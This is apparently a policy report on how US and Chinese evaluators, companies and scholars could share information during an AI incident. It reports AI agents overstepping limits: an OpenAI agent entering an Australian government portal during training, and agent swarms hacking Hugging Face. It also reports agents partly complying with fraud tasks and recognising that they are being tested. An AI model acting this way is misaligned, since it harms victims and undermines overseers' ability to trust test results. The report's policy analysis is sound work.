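| Languages | English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin, Telugu |
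| Material | About 700 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model past its safeguards | 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks, with simulated tools |
| Average share of acceptable results | 85.1% and 73.7% | About 46% and 23% |
| Disagreement between AI judges and people | Up to 18.9%, in Japanese | 15–36% for one judge, 23–41% for the other |

Singapore ran the main multilingual test and the main fraud and leak test on its own software, Moonshot. The other institutes translated the material or checked translations, then judged the answers in their own languages using Singapore's guide. Australia and Japan also repeated the Mandarin and Japanese runs in 2025 on slightly different set-ups, France tried different instructions for the AI judge, and Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks.

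*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compares the institutes' roles across all three exercises. The lead institutes always ran the models and built the analysis tools, while neither Canada nor Kenya is documented as running a model in any of them. A government that only labels a model's answers helps interpret them but has to trust someone else's account of how the model produced them. Neither China nor the United States would be likely to accept that role in a test led by the other.

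The disagreements over results offer lessons for an emergency. In the multilingual test, the AI judge often accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. One prompt asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model explained the practical requirements and recommended getting legal advice. The AI judge passed the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human annotator failed it because the detail seemed to encourage the act.

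Agents' behavior was harder to judge. Seah and colleagues describe a task to move money from stolen accounts, which the AI judges mistook for a harmless request. In other cases an agent started on a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. Human annotators counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some AI judges passed the agent because it had not finished the task. The annotators also disagreed among themselves, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

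Local law complicated matters further. Canada's institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the circumstances of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Vij and colleagues report that some prompts meant to test misuse no longer worked as tests in that setting.

All these people were on friendly terms and shared a guide. American and Chinese officials reading a log during an emergency would have neither advantage, and they would argue about similar points, such as whether a half-finished transfer counts as damage and whether a paused agent has stopped. They could agree beforehand on what words like "damage" and "stopped" mean.

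The better agent averaged 46 per cent, but it did not necessarily do harm in the other 54 per cent of tasks, because the scoring also failed agents that refused a harmless request or could not use the tools. A minister who saw only the average could easily mistake an incompetent agent for a dangerous one. In English, agents failed to carry out roughly 30 per cent of the harmless tasks.

Both exercises included Mandarin, but no institute from mainland China took part. The AI judges were usually more lenient than people, but in the agent test they were stricter than the Mandarin annotators. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that India, where most Telugu and Hindi speakers live, has no institute in the network. Chinese evaluators would bring language skills and knowledge of local law that the current members have to approximate.

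The network has since turned from joint testing towards written guidance. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after it. In February 2026 UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed points on which the members agreed, including that evaluators should state what a test is for before running it, report how uncertain the results are and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. The members completed their first guide to good practice by the Seoul meeting. The agreed practices would help anyone who had to brief a minister urgently, but the network's published plans concern measurement and do not include an emergency service.

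### China's testing bodies

The China AI Safety and Development Association is the nearest Chinese equivalent to a national institute. It can bring scientists from members such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory to a meeting, but no public record shows that it has the power to demand a company's logs or speak for the government.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) mentions another candidate, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. In 2024 CAICT published voluntary safety commitments, which 17 companies signed in the first round. In one respect it resembles CAISI more closely than the association does, because CAICT and CAISI both sit under an economic ministry and rely on companies' voluntary cooperation.

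An American evaluator looking for a partner would therefore find testing skill at the Shanghai laboratory, industry links at CAICT, and legal power over public AI services at the Cyberspace Administration.

Foreigners can learn little about Chinese safety testing from what companies publish. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31, including nine whose results were out by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately. If so, American evaluators would learn something new even from a list of what the companies test for.

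### Measuring the other side's models

Without an exchange, CAISI tests Chinese models on its own and publishes the results, often as a comparison with American products. In the opening summary of an earlier evaluation, CAISI said that DeepSeek's models lagged in "performance, cost, security and adoption" and warned of possible risks to US national security. Its later evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is more favourable on cost.

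CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published its findings on 1 May. It used nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) covering cyber skills, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Because the model is open-weight, CAISI could run it on rented machines without DeepSeek's help. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check that the model was working properly.

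CAISI combined the scores using a method from school examinations that treats models as students and tasks as questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results, then put the abilities on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a given task.

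| Test | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Translating programs between coding languages (PortBench, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, not public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Cyber challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32%, partly estimated |
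| Combined ability score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by 460 points, so its odds of solving a given task are more than ten times as high. CAISI put DeepSeek about eight months behind the American frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5, while DeepSeek's own report had placed it near American models that were only two months old. But CAISI's findings did not all favor American models. It also found DeepSeek cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, a comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks.

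Both non-public tests are among those with the largest gaps in the table. This may be because developers cannot prepare a model for questions they have never seen, or because those tests require different skills. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it had the results, which is reassuring. But DeepSeek cannot rerun the non-public tests, so a Chinese official would have to take some of the most damaging evidence on trust.

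The Chinese government does not appear to have replied officially to the evaluation. In October, the state newspaper China Daily published a very different measure. Its *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent, the smallest on record. According to the newspaper's report on the Brookings event, the figure came from Bloomberg Intelligence, which compared benchmark scores after DeepSeek released a newer model in September. Both claims can be true, because a small difference in scores can correspond to many months of development. On the science questions in CAISI's own table, DeepSeek is one point behind Opus 4.6.

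Chinese commentary on American security assessments has been sharper. In September 2026, the journal *Wenhua Zongheng* (文化纵横) published a translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report recommended that the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. The journal's introduction called this the product of confrontational thinking and said that talk of such threats was a way to lobby the American government to hold China back. The criticism was not aimed at CAISI, but readers who share that view would probably see CAISI's work the same way.

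American evaluators also test Chinese models with allies. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), released on 23 July 2026, covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that the model's overall score was 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for leading American models that the assessment did not name. One of the tests, ExploitBench, measured whether a model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

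Americans can download a leading Chinese model and try to reproduce what it did in an incident, but Chinese evaluators cannot do this with the best American models, because their developers keep them closed. Anthropic also excluded Chinese institutions from its early access to Claude Mythos. If an American agent got out of control in a Chinese bank, Beijing would depend on its developer or on CAISI for an explanation. With an open-weight Chinese model, the problem would be that its developer could not switch off copies running on other people's servers.

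Domestic politics limits what CAISI could offer in return. In February CAISI (2026) wrote that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network, whose other members are mostly allies. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that likened the spread of Chinese models to that of Huawei's telecoms equipment and concluded that the models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. That could be a reason to ask Chinese evaluators more questions, but an American official who proposed sharing test methods with them would have to defend the idea to a hostile Congress.

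### What rivals could exchange

Bucknall and colleagues look for technical work that rivals could share at an acceptable risk. They assess four areas of research for four dangers: the work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose secrets about other technology, or let a partner plant a hidden flaw.

| Area | What states might share | Main danger | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
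| Verification | Ways to check a claim, such as how much computing a company used to train a model | Inspectors learn about hardware, or one side builds in a way to cheat | Less difficult |
| Protocols | Common definitions and procedures, including for reporting incidents | A state shapes the rules to favour its own companies | Less difficult |
| Infrastructure | Test software or computing power | A partner uses it to build stronger models or tampers with it | More difficult |
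| Evaluations | Test methods or joint tests of models | The methods help bring out dangerous abilities | More difficult |

Evaluators' own speciality would thus be among the harder things to share. Verification is easier because it can be limited to confirming what one side has already stated, much as American and Soviet scientists jointly measured nuclear tests in 1988. Protocols are also easier because they mostly record what both sides know. The ranking rests on argument and precedent, since no rivals have tried all four. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, and a Chinese team might rank the dangers differently, for instance by giving more weight to the risks of having its data centres inspected.

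One of the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues suggest would fill a gap in the incident channel. It would set a common definition of an AI incident and rules on which incidents to report, what information to share and with whom. Evaluators could draft these in peacetime, and the finance officials could approve them. The evaluators would only have to agree on terms and on the contents of a first message, and would not need secret tests.

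Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed more ambitious topics at the Brookings event in October. According to China Daily, he mentioned testing for loss of control, dealing with models that may behave differently once they recognise a test, and building sandboxes that actually contain a model.

**Loss-of-control tests** measure whether a model could escape its operators' control, for example by copying itself to other machines. They are directly relevant to emergencies, but they are the most sensitive of Sheehan's topics because a careless or hostile developer could use a precise test to learn how close it was to building a model with this ability. The two sides could compare which behaviours they test for and which results would worry them, without sharing the detailed tasks.

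**Test recognition**, in which a model detects that it is being tested, makes any safety result harder to trust. In the network's July 2025 exercise, one agent invented personal data for a fake identity and then remarked that such simulations called for responsible use. Reviewers of the English runs found at least seven cases in which an agent seemed to recognize that its surroundings were simulated. Crude tools caused many of these cases, so more realistic tools would help. If an American model passed its safety tests because it recognized them, the results would mislead Beijing as much as Washington, so both sides have reason to compare warning signs of test recognition.

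**Sandbox design** would have mattered in the Medicare case. OpenAI's agent entered an Australian government portal during training and evaluation, so the company had not confined its actions to a closed environment. Bucknall and colleagues think cooperating on tests of control and supervision systems is less risky than cooperating on tests of the models themselves. Evaluators could agree on general rules, such as blocking outside connections by default and recording every attempted connection, without revealing any laboratory's layout.

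### Whether test methods help a rival

Critics can fairly object that a good test also helps the wrong people. To learn the worst a model could do, evaluators try to draw out its best performance on dangerous tasks. Bucknall and colleagues give a mild example of how such techniques spread. Telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers later put the instruction into their products. A test for hacking skill also lets a developer who wants that skill measure progress. Joint tests add the risk that a partner will gain access to the models or the machines that run them.

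The usual reply is to share selectively. In an essay that UK AISI summarises, Canada's institute recommends that evaluators publish the purpose and method of a test but withhold sensitive material, such as data on weapons or cyberattacks and successful ways around a model's safeguards. Bucknall and colleagues suggest working on less sensitive subjects, such as false or biased answers, and on the reliability of tests in general. They also cite a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

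This reply meets much of the objection, but biased answers, which are safe to discuss, have little to do with a runaway agent in a payment system. Cyber tests are far more relevant but far harder to share. Two evaluators could avoid this problem by each labelling the same set of invented agent logs, then comparing their labels and discussing the differences, as the network's members did with real test runs. They would learn where they disagree about harm without learning how capable the other side's models are.

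For a test with a live model, the two evaluators could use an older open-weight one that both can already download. Neither would have to give the other access to its computers, and each could repeat the whole test at home. This would also avoid the division of labour that Adan and colleagues found in the network, where some members interpret results that others produced.

### Whether evaluators could help in an emergency

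Evaluators are the most technically fluent officials either government has, but they work too slowly for an emergency. CAISI published its DeepSeek findings the month after its tests. Its Kimi K3 assessment appeared six days after Moonshot promoted the model at a Shanghai conference, which is still far too slow to help two hours into a banking failure. Much of the other CAISI work listed by NIST, its parent agency, concerns measurement guidance and tests for government purchasing. Neither CAISI nor its possible Chinese counterparts have publicly announced a desk that foreign governments can reach at night.

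Evaluators could still be useful within hours if someone else ran the desk. A duty officer could call a named evaluator at home and have her join the line to the other country. When time is short, France's institute advises evaluators to decide first what choice a test will inform and to start with light checks, as UK AISI reports. In the invented emergency, an evaluator might spend the first hour only on whether the traffic looks more like an agent retrying refunds or a person looking for secrets.

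An evaluator would need the logs to say what an AI agent did during an incident. CAISI's voluntary agreements with American developers are not publicly known to require a company to hand over logs of a live incident. A Chinese evaluator at a university or state laboratory might need a ministry's help to get them. Without the logs, an evaluator can explain only how such agents generally behave.

Evaluators also cannot commit their governments. CAISI has no legal power and its political position is fragile, so Chinese officials would have good reason to ask whether the president stood behind its assurances. The Chinese bodies that test models are no better placed to promise what the Party leadership or the armed forces will do. An evaluator on either side can credibly say that a log appears to show a malfunction, but the political assurance needed at hour 6 has to come from someone close to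 the leader.

Evaluators are therefore better suited to assisting a contact than to being the contact. Each government could name two or three of them as technical deputies to its incident line, put them on a rota and arrange their access to company records in advance. It would also have to decide which facts they may share with the other side without further permission, such as whether a model is still running or which addresses it is using. A deputy who had to clear each of those facts with a minister would save the other side little time.

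## Meetings between researchers at rival AI companies

An evaluator who joins an emergency call needs logs that the AI companies hold, so it might be quicker for the developer's own engineers to talk directly to people on the other side. Staff of American AI companies have met Chinese experts privately to discuss safety, but the public accounts of those meetings don't mention a direct line for use during incidents.

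### What a developer can find out in the first hours

If officials in state B send the developer of the refund agent a list of internet addresses and the times when payments failed, the developer's engineers can search for a customer whose agent was active at those times. If they find one, they can read the merchant's instructions, each action the agent took and the credential it used. They can see which version of the model was running, which matters because a fault in that version could affect thousands of other customers. They can also count the copies still running and cut them off.

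These records help only once someone searches them. OpenAI's security team documented the Medicare intrusion almost two months after it happened. Lim and Kok (2026) recount in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI later reported that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A victim's list of times and addresses may show the developer where to search.

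Developers can sometimes help with the defence too. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to fight off the attack with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the team. They used an open Chinese model instead (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). An engineer at one of the American companies might have been able to arrange an exception.

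Developers of open-weight models can do much less, since they don't have the logs from downloaded copies and can't switch those copies off. Even the developer of a closed model may need help. In the hypothetical emergency, only the company renting out the servers could quickly stop the leftover scripts.

An engineer cannot give the political assurance that B's leaders need at hour 6. She also cannot hand over everything she finds, because the logs contain the merchant's business data and perhaps the names of people waiting for refunds. Her employer may expect lawsuits, and its lawyers will want to read any statement before she makes it.

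### The Geneva meetings of 2023

The best-documented private talks took place in Geneva in July and October 2023, when scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese AI specialists. The Financial Times revealed the meetings in January 2024, and other outlets repeated its account, including Il Sole 24 Ore in *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions, according to Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging with Chinese* (2024).

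The Shaikh Group, which specialises in mediation in conflict regions such as the Middle East, led the talks. The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* notes that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu stayed away. Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not take part, according to DailyAI. Officials in the White House and the British and Chinese governments knew about the meetings, according to the newsletter Ben's Bites.

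The press accounts mention no agreement, joint paper or list of contacts from the Geneva meetings. But the meetings showed that company staff could talk to Chinese experts about safety with both governments' knowledge, and that a mediator from outside the AI industry could bring them together.

The guest list had a serious gap for emergencies. The Western participants worked for companies that could search logs and stop models, while the Chinese participants came from institutions that did not run the country's large commercial systems. If a Baidu model had caused trouble abroad, an OpenAI researcher could have called an acquaintance at Tsinghua, who would then have had to find someone at Baidu. Keeping the meetings secret probably helped people speak freely, but duty officers could not use contacts they had not been told about.

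### Contacts in 2025 and 2026

In the clearest recent example, the Chinese participant was again not a major developer. In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI, a Beijing safety group, visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced* (Maxwell, 2026), which draws on a Politico report, adds that Google DeepMind has joined discussions hosted by Concordia. American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would slow the development of advanced AI if the United States did the same. Some company staff also attend dialogues that scientists organise.

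These reports describe no direct meeting between an American and a Chinese developer. Such meetings may still have happened, since the Geneva talks went unreported for months.

In July 2026 a delegation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the commission's first trip to China in seven years. Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*, reported that some leading Chinese technology companies would not meet the delegation. Analysts saw this as a sign that Beijing was becoming more selective about AI diplomacy. But the commission reports annually on China's military, economic and technological development, so a company that refused to meet it could still welcome a conversation between engineers.

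American executives have asked governments to build a warning system. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council that countries should begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify each other's commitments and set up a global alert system. Roytburg reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared incident reporting. Three days before Amodei spoke, Bessent had proposed a system of government-to-government notices, and Lim and Kok called its lack of private-sector involvement a key omission.

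### Two industry arrangements with no link between them

American companies already have a way to warn one another. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body founded in 2023, signed a voluntary agreement to share safety and security information. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says it covers flaws in a model (such as a trick that defeats its safeguards), threats (such as an attempt to break into a company's systems), and newly discovered abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Only member companies may take part. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta ran the pilot.

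By early 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged collections of tricks for defeating safeguards, details of security flaws and improved safety procedures, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum planned a trial with companies outside its membership, starting with other leading developers, but did not name any candidates.

The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing arrangement is better suited to preparing for incidents than to handling them. In a May brief, the Forum (2026) distinguishes routine information sharing from formal reporting to an authority and from stopping an incident. It expects the developer concerned to lead the effort to stop an incident, with outside help where necessary. Members may use what they learn from each other to improve their emergency plans, but the published terms don't include a shared incident desk staffed overnight.

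Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed public safety commitments in December 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found these very similar to the commitments of developers elsewhere. The AI Industry Alliance of China coordinates the commitments, according to China Daily. Thirteen Chinese companies later signed commitments specifically on AI agents, according to Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China.

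Outsiders disagree about how much these promises change. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was missing from a second round, and that none of the Chinese signatories of separate international commitments made in Seoul had fulfilled them, though it also calls compliance patchy worldwide. DeepSeek's absence is weak evidence because it is disputed whether the second document was ready for companies to sign. A Chinese standards body has also issued guidelines for AI emergencies, but an earlier issue of AI Safety in China found that they mention the risks of the most advanced models only briefly.

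The Forum has rules for passing sensitive information between competitors, while the Chinese commitments mainly concern what each company does about its own models, so introducing the two groups would not be enough to join their arrangements. As a first step, the Forum and the Alliance could each name one person who knows whom to call at every member company, and neither would have to share any flaws or test results.

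### Company knowledge goes to its own government first

While testing unreleased models, researchers at two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, a discovery with consequences for every country. In a joint public statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm and withheld their methods.

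American agencies had issued public warnings three days earlier. The Record reported that Washington also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms in use. The information thus went from the companies to their own government, then to an ally and finally to the public. The companies' statement mentions no advance notice to China.

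This order made sense because someone who knows how to break widely used encryption can attack anyone who has not yet replaced it, so warning a rival early could have given that rival the means to attack. But if a runaway agent got into a Chinese bank, the bank would already be suffering the effects, and a prompt explanation would help both countries. After the Medicare intrusion, OpenAI did write directly to the foreign agency concerned, although that agency belonged to an ally. If a Chinese bank were affected, the company's lawyers would probably call Washington first unless they had an agreed procedure to follow instead.

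China's 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities require companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. The rules also bar them from sharing undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

Going through a government did not guarantee a clear message. On 2 December the National Security Agency, in its own notice, called the AI models' discovery of encryption flaws "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. A joint statement it issued that day with two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the conflicting warnings rattled markets. Beijing might read two such messages about an ongoing incident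 as an attempt to hide something, so one office should send the official version.

### What stands in the way of direct contact

**Competition law** forbids rivals to coordinate prices or output, and companies could use safety talks to hide such coordination. Warning a rival that an AI agent is running out of control in a payment system doesn't coordinate either. The Forum's members had lawyers define in advance what they could exchange, and a link with Chinese companies could use an even shorter list. The law would be a much greater obstacle to a joint slowdown, an idea Concordia's staff discussed on their American trip. Competitors who agreed to delay their products would probably need their governments' approval.

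Export controls are harder for companies to handle alone. American export law covers technical information as well as goods, so an engineer could break it by explaining a controlled model over the phone. The rules can also change suddenly. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled access to them, according to The Greek Courier (2026), a blog that appears to have reposted a CNBC report. Beijing was reportedly considering limits on exports of its own advanced models, as Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* noted. Each government could issue a standing permission to share basic incident facts that would not help anyone build a model, such as the addresses an agent is using and whether it is still running.

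Sharing extracts from an agent's log, rather than the full log, helps protect trade secrets. The full log may include the model's written reasoning, which a competitor could use to train its own system. The victim mostly needs the times, the commands run on its own machines and a list of stolen credentials. If B doubts the extract, an evaluator in A could read the full log in confidence and confirm that the extract matches it.

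Accusations of copying have made these contacts more difficult. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to extract the output of American models. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. China called the charge "groundless", Lim and Kok reported. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been sharing information to detect such copying since at least April, according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026). They share it through the Forum, according to a blog post, *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*. If so, Chinese companies would have to send their warnings to a body that also helps gather evidence against them.

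An American engineer who asked Moonshot which customer was behind an incident might therefore seem to be collecting evidence. The two sides could agree to use incident messages only to stop the incident, much as the Forum limits what members may do with shared information. Both sides would also have to answer the same questions. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says in AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* that cooperation depends on reciprocity and that China would reject compliance frameworks that the United States defined alone.

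Both governments would consider the risk of espionage, although the public accounts of these meetings include no case of it. An engineer who knows a leading model's weak points is a valuable target for foreign intelligence, and her own security service may become suspicious of her after a few friendly trips. Companies can send people in pairs, meet in a neutral country and inform both governments beforehand, as happened with the Geneva talks. These precautions are sensible, but they make direct contact somewhat slower and more formal, and so less attractive.

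### Engineers on call behind an official line

The alternative is for each government to run the line while companies keep engineers ready to join it. The duty officer takes the call, finds the right company and brings in its engineer.

| | Direct contact between companies | Engineers behind an official line |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0: nobody knows whose model it is | The caller has to guess which company to ring | The duty officer can ask every developer on the list |
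| Hour 2: technical questions | Fast, if the right engineer answers | Almost as fast if she joins the call, slow if the officer relays messages |
| Hour 6: political assurance | Unavailable | The duty officer can pass the request to the leader's office |
| Permission to share facts | The company takes the legal risk | The government can clear a list beforehand |
| Relations are frozen | May survive, if the companies' governments allow it | May close along with other official contacts |
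| Likely distortion | The company plays down its fault | Officials delay or edit the facts |

The official line is the better main route, mostly for the reasons in the first and third rows of the table. It also fits what some Chinese specialists want. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that designated contacts, agreed incident categories and emergency procedures would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis.

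For the arrangement to work, each large developer and each large company that rents out servers would need an engineer who can be reached at any hour and has permission to stop a customer's job. She should speak to the other side herself, with the official listening. The duty officer should also call her occasionally without warning to time her response.

Direct meetings would be useful in peacetime. Engineers who meet can learn what their counterparts mean by words such as "contained", and will recognise each other's voices later. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has proposed joint or parallel exercises on AI risks, according to AI Safety in China. Company engineers could take part in those exercises.

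A freeze in contact between the two governments would still delay warnings. They could reduce the delay by agreeing in advance that a developer may always send one short notice straight to the victim, with a copy to its own government. The notice would say that the company believes its model is involved, whether it has stopped the model, and how to reach the engineer. A bank that is losing money by the minute could then get the message without waiting for the two ministries to start speaking again.

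## Academic and think-tank dialogues between US and Chinese experts

Washington and Beijing held no official AI dialogue for more than two years after the Geneva meeting of May 2024 (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). During that gap, professors and former officials from both countries met several times, and scientists signed joint statements about the dangers of AI. Some of them have known each other for years, but contacting a counterpart in an emergency is of little use if that person cannot get a warning to a minister.

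### How the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue works

In July 2019 Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy held a session on AI at the World Peace Forum in Beijing. Afterwards people from Brookings asked Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired the centre, about starting a US–China dialogue on AI and national security. The first round took place that October. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, gave this account in the 2025 Brookings webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*.

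By June 2026 the two teams had held 14 rounds, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). That is about one every six months. They meet in neutral countries and met online during the pandemic. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have paid for the work.

Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, was leading the American team by the January 2025 webinar. Other American participants include Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at the Hoover Institution, and R. David Edelman, a former official who directs a project on technology and national security at MIT. Chris Meserole helped start the dialogue while at Brookings and now heads the Frontier Model Forum. On the Chinese side, Lu Chuanying specialises in cybersecurity and Dong Ting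 in technology and non-traditional security threats. Xiao can draw on a pool of more than 20 other Chinese experts, who contribute even when they do not attend.

Most participants in track 2 talks on AI come from foreign policy and the military, and few are technical or industry experts, according to an article on the website China-US Focus. The people named above largely fit that description.

Before the early rounds, each team sent the other memos on agreed topics. Meserole thought the most valuable memos described how AI systems can fail. If American planners believed that their Chinese counterparts did not understand these failures, they might decide that safeguards would only slow them down, and Chinese planners might reason the same way. The memos gave each team evidence that the other understood the failures.

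The teams also worked through invented incidents, which the two sides took turns proposing. The subjects ranged from the accidental use of AI-enabled conventional weapons to AI and nuclear use, and Schneider found that each side's choices revealed which dangers it feared most. She wrote her own scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team.

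These games resemble a tabletop exercise, but they train judgment and leave out procedure. In the invented refund emergency, a mixed team might foresee that B's leaders would interpret the leftover scripts as a broken promise. But the participants describe no game that involved a real duty desk, so the team would still not know which office in A to call.

The teams noticed early on that they lacked common definitions. In Munich in February 2024, they discussed the first six entries of a glossary, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". As Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains, they compared definitions that agencies in each country had already published, rather than negotiating one for each term. Dong said that discussing a phrase such as "meaningful human control" helped the teams see why their countries understood it differently.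 Evaluators could compare their terms for incidents in the same way.

Lu doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or surpasses people at mental work in general), but Xiao said other Chinese experts strongly believed it was coming. An official who shared Lu's doubts and took the name "SI incident" literally might see little reason to prepare for one.

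### Whether the dialogue influenced governments

Edelman makes modest claims for the dialogue. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded during a UN conference, he said it rests on mutual interest because the two governments do not trust each other. Participants can explore where policies might overlap while their governments keep "total deniability". Officials rarely have time for long studies and discussions, so outsiders can do some of that work for them. But he did not think a track 2 group could ever claim more access than official negotiators have. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, added that progress was "very jagged", as some meetings seemed to achieve nothing and others moved the work forward quickly.

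Others involved have claimed more. At the webinar, Kahl said the teams had agreed that humans should control nuclear launch decisions, and that he was proud Biden and Xi had endorsed the principle in Lima. Minderoo's founder, Andrew Forrest, credited the glossary with the progress on nuclear weapons.

The dialogue may have influenced the Lima statement, but this is unproven. The dates are consistent with some influence, since Brookings listed human control of nuclear weapons among the teams' shared understandings before the Geneva talks, about half a year before Lima. But neither Kahl nor Forrest named a participant who took the idea to an official, or an official who used it. Kahl could plausibly have passed it on because he had served in the Biden administration, but he did not say that he had briefed anyone. If MacCarthy and Schonander are right that each government already favoured the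 policy for its own reasons, the dialogue need not have played any part. However, a deniable dialogue would leave few public traces even if it succeeded.

The Geneva meeting is a clearer test, and its result is discouraging. By then the teams had been talking for more than four years, and their article had suggested subjects for the officials, including unintended military escalation and AI-aided attacks on hospitals and power grids. Yet Hass called the official meeting "shambolic" and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda. The teams had compared the two countries' concerns and were well placed to prevent that, but the officials either did not consult them or did not make enough use of their advice.

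### The scientists' dialogue

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together computer scientists and some governance experts. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua convened the first meeting in October 2023. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the meetings, accepts no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

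| Meeting | Main proposals | Link to decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Research and policies to prevent unacceptable risks from advanced AI | Took place just before Britain's AI Safety Summit |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines, such as a ban on AI that can copy itself, seek power or deceive its creators | Scientists met senior Chinese officials and chief executives |
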